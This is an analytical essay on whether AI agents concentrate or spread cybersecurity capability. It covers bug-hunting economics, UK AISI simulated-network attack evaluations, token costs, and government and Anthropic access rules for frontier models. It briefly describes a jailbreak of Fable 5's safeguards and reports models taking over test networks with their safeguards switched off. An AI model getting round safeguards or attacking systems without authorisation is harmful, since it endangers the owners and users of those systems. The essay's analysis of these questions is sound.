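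An agent could help an amateur attacker without being a better hacker than an expert. Schneier and colleagues name speed, scale, scope and sophistication as four ways in which it could be useful, and think that excelling in one is enough. A mediocre attack that a criminal can try on 10,000 companies may pay better than a brilliant one on a single bank. They expect the most skilled attackers to keep an edge for now, but a criminal who wants to lock up a clinic's files needs only one way in, which makes the attack close to a threshold task.

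The clinic can use agents too. Schneier and colleagues think defenders may eventually find and repair flaws in the software they run without waiting for its maker, though they call this speculation. They compare AI to IDA Pro, a program that let many more people do the slow manual work of figuring out how software behaves. A clinic with nobody to install the repairs would gain little, while the criminal needs only the attack. Of the arguments that AI will empower amateurs, the one about criminals depends least on institutions changing, and it is also the one whose outcome few people would welcome.

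### A tool that everyone has

In a contest, a tool that everyone has gives nobody an advantage. Suppose a company pays $10,000 to the first person who reports a certain flaw, and ten specialists are equally likely to find it. Each would earn $1,000 on average. If agents let 1,000 people search equally well, a hundred times as many people can do the work, but each would earn only $10 on average, which may not cover the cost of running the agent.

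Some people will also have better tools than others. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that when AI agents negotiate with each other, the side with the weaker agent predictably loses. Proposed remedies include a basic agent for everyone and rules that match agents of similar ability. Both would be hard to implement, and a bug hunter cannot require rivals to use a weaker model.

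People may also differ in how much they use the tools they have. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) examines how people set up agents on the code-sharing site GitHub and finds that better-paid occupations adopt them more. The link weakens by about two-fifths after accounting for education and for how well current AI can handle each occupation's tasks, which suggests that part of the gap comes from the kind of work people do. Still, one would not expect better-paid occupations to adopt agents more if agents were mainly reaching people whom the professions had shut out.

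The objection about contests is weak for threshold tasks. A family that learns from an app that a wall in its house is dangerous is safer, no matter how many other families have the same app. Amateurs gain ability at this kind of work even if they earn no money from it.

A harder problem for amateurs is knowing whether the AI is right. Xu and colleagues point out that people who don't know the field can't tell its mistakes from its correct answers. An expert can reject a bad answer in seconds, while a beginner may act on it, so the same model can be more useful to the expert, who needed it less. This matters little for an exploit, because an automatic check can confirm that it works, but there is no such check for a diagnosis.

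Even where judgment matters today, it may not protect experts for long. Autor and Thompson note that in chess and Go, a person and a machine playing together could beat either one alone, but only briefly, until the machines improved enough that the human partner no longer helped. If the same happens in bug hunting, amateurs will no longer be at a disadvantage for lacking judgment, but they will still compete with people who can afford to run more agents.

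## The case that scarcity moves to the next step of the work

Suppose a software company can find ten flaws a week, check twelve and repair fifteen. It repairs all ten that it finds. AI agents then let it find 1,000 a week. The company now repairs twelve, and the other 988 wait for someone to check them. Hiring another person to check flaws would increase repairs right away, while adding another agent to find them would not. If AI takes over the checking as well, repairs rise to fifteen, and hiring more people to write repairs becomes worthwhile.

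On this third view, owning the agents or learning to use them brings little advantage once everyone can find flaws easily. The advantage goes to whoever holds the next scarce input, and that input differs by field. A drug company that can design a thousand promising molecules in a day still needs laboratories and people with hands-on skill to make and test them. A law firm whose AI drafts contracts still needs a lawyer the client can hold responsible. In open-source software, someone with authority over the project still has to accept the repair and release it. Since the scarce input may belong to an expert, a rich company or an unpaid volunteer, capability could centralize in one field and spread in another.

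### Why checking may stay expensive

Producing an answer gets cheaper as computing does, but checking it can take the time of someone with experience. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of the economy on this difference. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can.) In their model, a company can safely hand a task i to AI only if

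c_A(i) < w and c_H(i) < B.

Here c_A(i) is the cost of having AI do the task, and w is the wage of a person who could do it instead. The cost of having a person check the result is c_H(i), and B is the most the company will spend on checking. The AI has to cost less than the person, and the check has to cost no more than B.

For example, an AI might produce a roof's calculations for $2, while an engineer would charge $600. If an engineer can check the AI's calculations for $150 and the builder would pay up to $300 for the check, the task meets both conditions. The AI could also write the builder a ten-year business strategy for $2, but nobody would know for years whether it was any good.

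Catalini and colleagues write the cost of checking as

c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S,

where w is now the checker's pay, t(i) is the time before the truth about the result comes out, and S is the checker's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds and a bad investment only after years. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often recognize a bad result without waiting. But if experts' pay rises faster than their speed, the best checkers cost more per result as well as per hour.

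More computing makes work easier to produce but doesn't directly make it easier to check. It may even make checking harder, because AI takes over the routine work that gives juniors experience, so fewer of them become experts who can check the output.

Checkers may not be well paid even if checking is scarce. Catalini and colleagues expect many companies to use AI without checking its work where the AI is cheap but a check would cost more than B. B depends largely on who pays for mistakes. A hospital that patients can sue will spend more on checking than a company whose errors harm strangers, so the demand for experts depends on the law as well as technology.

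### What a confirmed flaw costs

These equations give only the direction of change. For amounts of money, vulnerability research is a better guide. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, divide the cost of a search for flaws into five parts:

C_total = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T.

C_G is the cost of generating candidate reports, mainly the bill for the model. C_V covers validating them, which means reproducing each flaw and removing duplicates. C_I covers proving impact by showing what an attacker could do with the flaw. C_R covers packaging a fix with tests and an explanation, and C_T covers triage, including the maintainer's review and the release. The $50 spent on the run that found the old OpenBSD flaw counts only toward C_G.

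To get the cost of a confirmed flaw, Pesoli and colleagues add generation and validation and divide by the number of reports that turn out to be real vulnerabilities:

C_finding = (C_G + C_V) / (N × π),

where N is the number of candidate reports and π is the share confirmed.

Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox for vulnerabilities and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which makes the browser. Mozilla accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of those as high severity, so it received about five reports for each vulnerability and eight for each high-severity one.

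Those counts are public but the costs aren't, so Pesoli and colleagues assumed that the model and its supporting software cost $5,000 to $20,000, that checking a report took half an hour to two hours, and that the checker's time cost $100 to $250 an hour. The table shows the results with all three at the bottom of their ranges and with all three at the top.

| | Lowest assumptions | Highest assumptions |
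|---|---|---|
| Model, for all 112 reports | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Checking, for all 112 reports | $5,600 | $56,000 |
| Model, per accepted vulnerability | $227 | $909 |
| Checking, per accepted vulnerability | $255 | $2,545 |
| Both, per accepted vulnerability | $482 | $3,455 |
| Both, per high-severity vulnerability | $757 | $5,429 |

If the model cost $5,000, each report cost about $45 to generate. Human checking would then cost more than the model across the whole assumed range, which starts at $50 a report. If the model cost $20,000, each report cost about $179 to generate, and checking would cost more only if it took longer than about 1 hour and 47 minutes per report at $100 an hour, or about 43 minutes at $250 an hour.

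The other 90 reports described real bugs, and Mozilla has fixed most of them, according to its *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*. Mozilla had asked Anthropic to send its findings in bulk without confirming each one. The combined cost is only $95 to $679 per bug across all 112.

Half an hour per check may also be an overestimate, because the reports came with test cases. If the test cases cut each check to six minutes and an engineer costs $150 an hour, checking all 112 reports would cost $1,680, well below the lowest assumed bill for the model. Pesoli and colleagues present their figures as a sensitivity check. The figures show that checking can easily cost as much as the model, but not that it did at Mozilla.

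The formula is more useful for estimating how the cost of a confirmed flaw changes as models get cheaper. Even if the model were free, each confirmed flaw would cost the price of one check divided by the share of reports that are real. If a check takes an hour and costs $150, and 22 of every 112 reports are real, as with Firefox, that comes to $764.

A cheaper model can raise the cost of each confirmed flaw if more of its reports are false. Suppose one model produces 100 reports for $10,000, of which 20 are real, and another produces 100 for $1,000, of which five are real. If checking each report takes an hour and costs $150, a confirmed flaw costs $1,250 with the first model and $3,200 with the second.

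The ability to turn many suspected bugs into a few reliable reports is therefore valuable. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Pesoli and colleagues expect bounty programs to pay less for a bare suspicion and more for a report that comes with a test and a patch. HackerOne also expects routine findings to earn less.

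Attackers don't incur C_R or C_T, but a lack of cheap exploits may not be what limits them. A criminal who can already buy a working password gains little from a cheaper exploit. Pesoli and colleagues cite a 2025 Verizon report in which attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 20% of breaches and by abusing credentials, such as stolen passwords, in 22%.

### From checking to repairing at Mozilla

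Checking bug reports didn't stay scarce at Mozilla for long. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), open-source projects had mostly known AI bug reports as "unwanted slop" a few months earlier. Answering a plausible but wrong report took far more work than producing one. After fixing the first batch of bugs from Anthropic, Mozilla built its own system of agents. These agents test each suspected flaw by running the program, as Anthropic's did, and dismiss any they can't reproduce.

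Mozilla's engineers also generally don't build an exploit to find out how dangerous a bug is. They treat certain kinds of memory error as serious based on how the program crashes, which leaves more time for finding and fixing other bugs.

Work then piled up at the next step, fixing the bugs. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. More than 100 people contributed code, while others tested fixes and managed releases. Mozilla describes long days and says every bug still needs "care and attention to properly fix".

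This is good evidence that scarcity can move from one step of the work to the next within months. The evidence that income moves with it is weaker. Firefox's engineers became busier, but people like them earn more only if they can charge for the extra work, and volunteer maintainers usually can't.

### If AI takes over the later steps too

Mozilla's experience also supports the strongest argument against this view. If AI could take over so much of the checking in a few months, it may take over repair next, and then whatever follows, until every step runs on computing power and capital is the only scarce resource.

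Automation has started to reach software repair. Anthropic has been researching agents that write a patch, then use tools to try to trigger the original flaw again and to run the program's usual tests in case the patch broke something else. Anthropic still advises maintainers to review these patches as strictly as those from any outside contributor.

Catalini and colleagues also expect companies to train the next AI model on checkers' corrections, which would help to automate checking. But once a machine can do a check, such as running a standard test, they count it as production. Human checking therefore stays scarce partly by definition, and the practical question is how much of it is left.

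Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find that it can be cheapest for a company to let AI do an unbroken run of steps, even some that people do better. For instance, an engineer might judge the severity of a flaw slightly better than an agent, but if agents do the steps before and after, bringing in the engineer may cost more than the better judgment is worth. The paper also finds that AI is more likely to do a step in practice if it does the neighboring ones.

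Economists have long noted that when some work becomes cheaper, work that doesn't can take a growing share of spending, which is much the same idea as scarcity moving to the next step. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which machines improve as they accumulate data. When tasks depend on one another, automation in this model spreads fast enough to outweigh the shift in spending, and capital's share of income keeps growing. Catalini and colleagues discuss a similar model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which total wages don't fall below their earlier level but labor's share of income shrinks toward zero. They disagree with its conclusion because they expect human checking to remain essential.

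Such models show where automation leads if AI can learn every essential task. So far, the evidence on whether AI can repair security flaws is mixed. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six complicated flaws under varied instructions. Their patches often closed only some of the routes to a flaw, or passed the tests without removing the cause. Wheeler reports in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* that only 26% of the patches fixed the flaw completely without materially changing how the program behaved.

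Wheeler also describes a rebuttal by the security firm Trail of Bits, which found that some of the instructions given to the models specified the wrong fix or prohibited running tests, and that 86% of the patches blocked the exploit supplied. Both percentages can be right, because a patch can reject the exact input that one exploit uses but leave the underlying flaw open to other attacks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* that benchmarks often miss this difference. The 26% figure will probably soon be out of date, because it comes from difficult flaws and from models that both companies have since improved on.

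The burden of reviewing patches may last longer. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that judging a patch to a complicated flaw often takes at least as much understanding as writing one. If an engineer needs five hours to understand the flaw and one hour to write the repair, an AI-written patch saves only the hour of writing.

A company could ask another AI to review the patch. Suppose 10% of patches are bad and the reviewer catches nine out of ten bad ones. Then 1% of all patches are bad and get through. But if the reviewer has the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the patches, it might miss six out of ten bad ones, and the figure would rise to 6%. Catalini and colleagues worry that companies will trust such checks because they are cheap. Running the program is a safer check, because a crash happens no matter how similar the two models are.

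Some repairs need a decision that technical skill can't supply. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, imagines a database that should show patient records only to doctors who are US citizens, but also shows them to nurse practitioners. If nobody wrote that rule down, no one can find the mistake by reading the code. Saxe thinks AI can help fix memory errors with little human involvement, but in this case someone at the hospital has to decide who may see the records. That person needs authority over the hospital's data but may know nothing about security, so the scarce input is no longer technical expertise.

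The ability to take responsibility for failures may also stay scarce, which could favor those with capital even if AI never learns to do every step. Catalini and colleagues expect customers to pay for a guarantee that an AI's work is sound. A firm offering one needs experts who can judge the work and enough money to cover the loss if they are wrong. Two excellent auditors can't credibly promise to pay for a $50 million failure, but an insurer can hire them and make that promise. Top experts may therefore gather in a few large firms, much as three appraisers ended up signing all the violin certificates. They could earn a great deal, but they would depend on someone else's capital.

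### How to tell whether only capital is left

A steep fall in the human hours spent on each repair would be one sign that people no longer limit how many bugs get fixed. Pesoli and colleagues suggest counting accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. Mozilla would have passed that limit if a handful of its engineers could fix another 423 security bugs in a month and the fixes held up.

The fixes would have to hold up, because companies can also save hours by no longer checking them. A rise in reopened bugs or later break-ins would suggest that companies had stopped checking. That rise could take years to appear, since a bad fix does no visible harm until someone exploits it.

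Pay would help show where the scarcity had gone. While scarcity is moving between human steps, pay should rise for the people who do the step that is short, at least where they can charge for it. If pay fell for finders, checkers and repairers while the amount of accepted work kept growing, and no other workers gained, scarcity would probably have left human work altogether. The income would then have gone to the owners of capital if profits rose at the firms that own the computing or guarantee the results, and to customers if prices fell.

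Insurance premiums might be the most convincing evidence. If an insurer charged the same to cover software whether or not a person had reviewed it, the insurer would be betting its own money that human review no longer mattered.

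## Does a bigger compute budget keep buying more capability?

The case that automation favors those with more capital depends on extra spending still producing results after the easy finds are gone. The most useful measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests what AI models can do.

### A simulated company network

AISI built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per run. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished three of its ten runs and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack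 simulations* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten.

Models were still making progress at the largest budgets AISI tried, and it expected Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. But the network had no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results are therefore weak evidence about intruders who get only one chance.

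Progress rose much more slowly than token use. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of earlier models on the same network, found that each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same amount of progress. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes the same pattern in shorter security tasks, where each doubling of the tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Suppose a hobbyist's budget gives a 40% chance of success and each doubling adds four points. A rival with 100 times the budget, which is between six and seven doublings, would have a chance of about 67%, a real advantage but far smaller than the difference in budget.

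A budget can also be too small to achieve anything, since someone who runs out of money halfway through an attack may gain nothing from it. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the 32-step network with fewer than 30 million tokens. The tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would take, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's.

An agent that has made a fatal mistake or started down a dead end wastes whatever it spends afterwards. AISI and the security company Irregular therefore looked at the cost per success, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As they raised the limit on each attempt, this cost first fell and then rose. A rich buyer can stop each attempt near the point where the cost per success is lowest and spend the rest on new attempts or other targets. Attacking 100 similar networks this way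 should cost about 100 times as much as attacking one and produce about 100 times as many successes, so a buyer with plenty of targets needn't face the diminishing returns that come from spending more on a single target.

All of this applies to work that an agent can check for itself. On HealthBench, a test of medical knowledge and advice, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps little when feedback is weak or missing.

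### Security as proof of work

Some cryptocurrencies use a system called proof of work, in which computers compete to solve puzzles that reward only raw computation. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Drew Breunig (2026) argues from AISI's results that security now works similarly. Breunig writes that to protect a system, its owner must spend more tokens looking for exploits than attackers will, and that being clever earns no advantage.

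Breunig expects software companies to add a third stage after writing and reviewing code, in which agents attack the code until the budget runs out. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who shared the argument, highlights the implication that open-source libraries become more valuable because their users can split the cost of securing them. If 1,000 companies each paid $20, they could fund a $20,000 search for vulnerabilities that none of them would have paid for alone. Breunig concedes that attackers also have more reason to spend money on a library that many companies use.

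Breunig also writes that no model showed signs of diminishing returns, which is true only in the sense that progress hadn't stopped. If each doubling of the budget adds the same amount of progress, each extra dollar adds less than the one before.

Breunig's figure of $12,500 a run is probably far too high. It multiplies 100 million tokens by $125 per million, Mythos Preview's price for output tokens. But most of the tokens an agent uses are input, because at each step it normally resends the model the record of its work so far, and this repeated input is usually billed at a discount.

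AISI's own costs were much lower. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Pesoli and colleagues list Opus 4.6 at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, a fifth of Mythos Preview's prices. A 100-million-token run with Mythos Preview would therefore cost about $425, assuming the same ratio of tokens read to tokens written and the same discounts.

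| | Every token at the writing price | Estimate from AISI's Opus bill |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 100 million tokens | $12,500 | $425 |
| Ten runs | $125,000 | $4,250 |
| Each of the three completed attacks | $41,667 | $1,417 |

The right-hand column is an estimate rather than a published bill. Mythos Preview may write more than Opus, which would raise the cost. But even at five times the estimate, a run would cost about $2,100, a sixth of Breunig's figure.

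A lower price doesn't refute the proof-of-work argument, because attackers and defenders both pay less, but it does let more people take part. Few individuals could spend $125,000 on ten attempts, while a small business or a determined criminal could afford $4,250.

### More runs or a better model

The programmer antirez, who created the database Redis, thinks proof of work is the wrong analogy. Enough computing will eventually solve a cryptocurrency puzzle, but a model that searches the same code repeatedly will at some point have tried every line of reasoning it is capable of. After that, more runs don't help because the limit is the model's intelligence.

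antirez's example is the old OpenBSD flaw, with its combination of mistakes. When antirez gave the code to weak models, some complained about the missing check at the start of the range, but they didn't understand why it mattered. antirez expects them never to get there, however many tokens they use. On this view the winners will be those with better models and faster access to them.

Carlini and colleagues ran their models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a scale of one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control of the program's execution, on ten separate targets. Both models had the same number of runs, so the difference came from the model, though one may have used more tokens per run.

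Using more computing to run a model can make up for some of its weakness. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing needs about 25 times as much computing to run in order to perform as well. It also found that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens, which limits how much weakness extra computing can make up for. AISI found no such limit up to 100 million tokens on its network, but it may not have used enough tokens to reach one.

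The same increase in spending also seems to buy more capability for someone with the best model than for someone with an older one. AISI estimated the longest security task, measured in human working time, that a model would have an 80% chance of completing. When AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes to four hours for one recent model, and from roughly two hours to 14 for the strongest models.

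### Falling prices

The cost of doing a given task is meanwhile falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games had fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on one test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004. At 13-fold a year, a $425 attack would cost $33 after one year and about $2.50 after two.

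None of the five tests measures security. The decline in the cost of reaching a particular score also slows, from about 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr asks how much of the decline comes from AI companies selling at a loss with investors' money. If investors stopped covering the losses, some of the decline could reverse.

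Still, the latest security results fit the same trend. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and time of 15.4 hours (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The fastest run cost about $50. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had a median cost of $429 and took 42.6 hours.

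AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every attempt. This supports antirez, because only a better model could do the job at the budgets AISI allowed. But once a model was good enough, the job cost less than half the estimated $425 for a single attempt by Mythos Preview on the much easier network in April.

Zero Energy also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so ordinary customers are unlikely to get the same results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model's abilities didn't extend to fully hardened targets. Its success rate on tests of avoiding detection was 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it was clearly better than Sol at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

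### What $200 can find

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, with several dozen findings from 1,000 runs at about $20 each, shows how these prices affect a person with little money. Suppose "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each from a different run, and that every run is equally likely to succeed regardless of the others. The chance p that a run finds something is then between 2.4% and 4.8%, and the chance of at least one finding in n runs is

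1 − (1 − p)^n.

A hobbyist with $200 can afford ten runs, which gives a 22% to 39% chance of finding a flaw. If the price then falls 13-fold, the same $200 pays for 130 runs, and the chance rises to at least 96%. The most serious flaw is harder to find. If one run in 1,000 finds it, the same price drop raises the hobbyist's chance from 1% to 12%.

Now add a rival with $20,000 who searches the same code.

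| | At $20 a run | After a 13-fold price fall |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist's runs | 10 | 130 |
| Rival's runs | 1,000 | 13,000 |
| Hobbyist's chance of finding anything, with no rival | 22% to 39% | 96% to 99.8% |
| Hobbyist's chance of finding the most serious flaw, with no rival | 1% | 12% |
| Hobbyist's share of all runs | 1% | 1% |

If both search at the same time and only the first to report a flaw gets paid, the hobbyist has about a 1% chance of being first to any flaw they eventually find. The fall in price doesn't change this. With 1% of the spending, the hobbyist should win about 1% of the prizes, which is as good a return per dollar. But that share won't provide a living, and most months might bring nothing.

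The hobbyist does worse if the rival searches first and fixes every flaw it finds. At $20 a run, a flaw that one run in 1,000 can find has a 37% chance of surviving the rival's search. If it survives, the hobbyist's ten runs have a 1% chance of finding it, so the hobbyist's overall chance is about one in 270. After the price fall, the flaw has only about two chances in a million of surviving the rival's 13,000 runs. Cheaper tokens let the hobbyist search more thoroughly, but the rival will almost certainly have fixed the flaw already.

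A maintainer who wants to make a program safer has a threshold task and benefits from the same drop in price. The maintainer doesn't need to be the first to find a flaw, as long as whoever finds it reports it. The maintainer can now search fairly well for $200, and flaws reported by richer bounty hunters help further.

Attackers don't report the flaws they find, so a maintainer has to find them first. Whether that requires outspending the attacker depends on how rare the remaining flaws are. If a maintainer makes 10,000 runs and fixes every flaw they find, a flaw that one run in 1,000 detects has less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving. An attacker who makes a million runs therefore gains almost nothing from such flaws. But a flaw that only one run in a million detects has a 99% chance of surviving the maintainer's search, and an attacker who pays for a million runs will probably find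 it. Those runs would cost $20 million at the original price and about $1.5 million after the price fell, which a state could afford but a hobbyist could not.

### Where the assumption of independent runs fails

Before Anthropic's runs began, a model ranked the files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and the agents started with the most promising ones. The runs therefore weren't really independent or equally likely to succeed. This ordering favors small budgets, because someone who copied the method with only ten runs would probably do better than the table suggests, while the last few hundred runs of a large search would do worse than average.

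Findings may also come in clusters. If 12 runs produced all 48 findings, four each, only 1.2% of runs would have produced any. The hobbyist's chance of at least one finding with $200 would be 11%, not 39%.

A bigger compute budget helps least when it is spent repeating the same search. At a constant rate, 13,000 runs would produce between 312 and 624 findings. But if the model can recognize only 60 flaws in the program, most of those findings would be duplicates. Spending more would then uncover the same flaws sooner but reveal few new ones. A better model could recognize flaws that the first one can't, and the rate of discovery might rise again.

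### Factoring records and idle GPUs

The search may run out of flaws to find, but more computing always helps with some tasks. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring, which here means working out which two prime numbers someone multiplied to make a much larger number. Researchers measure that difficulty by trying to factor published challenge numbers. The record had stood at 829 bits since February 2020. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored one of 896 bits.

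*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that Lu used Cognition's agent Devin and Weis used Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI models. An early Scientific American article said that Lu seemingly used no AI, but noted conflicting reports from Devin.

The agents did work that would otherwise have needed someone who understood both factoring software and GPUs, but the factoring still required an enormous amount of arithmetic. Cook's *New RSA number factored* puts the security of an 862-bit key at 74 bits, so breaking it takes roughly 2^74 steps, or 19 billion trillion. Lu and Weis ran the calculations on idle machines, which costs little extra for people whose employers already have many GPUs. A student with the same agent could probably get the software working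 too, but would have to rent GPUs or wait a very long time.

Weis said that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organizations with fleets of data-center GPUs. Making expertise easier to obtain increased the number of organizations that could break these keys, but left out people without the hardware. This example supports the argument that capital matters better than bug hunting does, because nobody can break a key through a lucky early run, as can happen when searching for bugs.

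### Data that would settle the question

Searching the same program twice would help estimate how many flaws a model can still find. Suppose two teams use the same model and budget, don't share results, and each confirm 40 flaws. If 32 of the flaws are the same, the model can probably find about 50 in total (40 × 40 ÷ 32). The teams have already found 48 of them, so a bigger budget would add few more. If only four are the same, the estimate is 400, and spending more should keep uncovering flaws for a long time. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, marking the fish they catch and counting how many they catch again. For software, the estimate tends to be too low because both teams will find the easy flaws.

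Repeating the experiment with ten times the budget would show whether new flaws run out, and repeating it with a newer model would show whether antirez is right about the limit. The teams would have to publish their full bills, including the cost of failed runs, and count each flaw only once. AISI could test attacks similarly by giving models several budgets on a network where defenders respond to alarms. If the success rate stopped rising at a few hundred dollars a run, more money would mainly let an attacker try more networks. If it kept rising into the millions, only the richest attackers could break into the best-defended networks.

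## Who is allowed to use the strongest models?

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to organizations it had chosen, so a hobbyist with $200 could not have bought ten of the runs that Anthropic made with it on OpenBSD. Access has widened a great deal since then. An individual can now apply to use Anthropic's Mythos models, but only an organization can get permission to write exploits with them. For part of June, customers needed the US government's approval as well.

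### The first 200 organizations

Anthropic called its program Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists launch partners that include Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and one nonprofit, the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software brought the group to about 50. In June the company added about 150 more organizations from over 15 countries, many of them in fields such as power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

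Anthropic looked for partners whose software would do catastrophic harm if someone attacked it successfully, and it estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It didn't say it was choosing them for their wealth, but an organization whose software matters to that many people is usually large. Freelance bug hunters could hardly qualify, because they look for flaws in other people's software.

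Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free credits for the partners, which included some of the world's richest companies. They paid Mythos Preview's token prices only after using these credits. If 200 organizations split the full $100 million evenly, each would get $500,000, enough for nearly 1,200 attacks of the size AISI tested at the estimated $425 a run.

Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. If the number is 200,000, the program had reached one in a thousand of them.

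### The government steps in

On June 2, 2026, the day Anthropic announced the expansion, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Under the order, developers could choose to let the government examine their strongest models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received them, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The order explicitly created no licensing requirement.

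Ten days later, the government barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was a public model with safeguards that blocked much security work, and Mythos 5 was a version without some of those safeguards. To be sure of complying, Anthropic turned both off for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. By Anthropic's account, it turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. But Alex Stamos, a former security chief at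 Facebook, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

On June 26, the Commerce Department let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers, whom the administration had approved. Fable 5, the model with more safeguards, came back on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

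Money does not always buy access to the strongest models. For two weeks in June, the richest bank in the world had no more access to Fable 5 than a student did. People who argue that automation favors those with the most capital usually assume that access can be bought.

It is still unclear what makes a customer trusted. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cited a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for their partner lists. A White House official replied that participation was voluntary and that the government didn't approve AI releases. In August, the administration finished its framework for reviewing models but didn't publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models and doesn't clearly define which of them are advanced or dangerous enough to be included.

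More than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration had previewed it for selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Small firms can't prepare for a review without seeing its requirements, while large firms whose staff already meet officials can at least ask what those officials want. Secrecy therefore probably hurts small firms more, even if officials treat every applicant alike.

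### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic has published much clearer rules. Its *Cyber Verification Program*, revised in October 2026, describes three tiers of access for security work, all of which include its Mythos models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| Main uses | Confirming flaws, studying malicious software, responding to attacks | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
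| Approved users | No default limit, but an individual's approval covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

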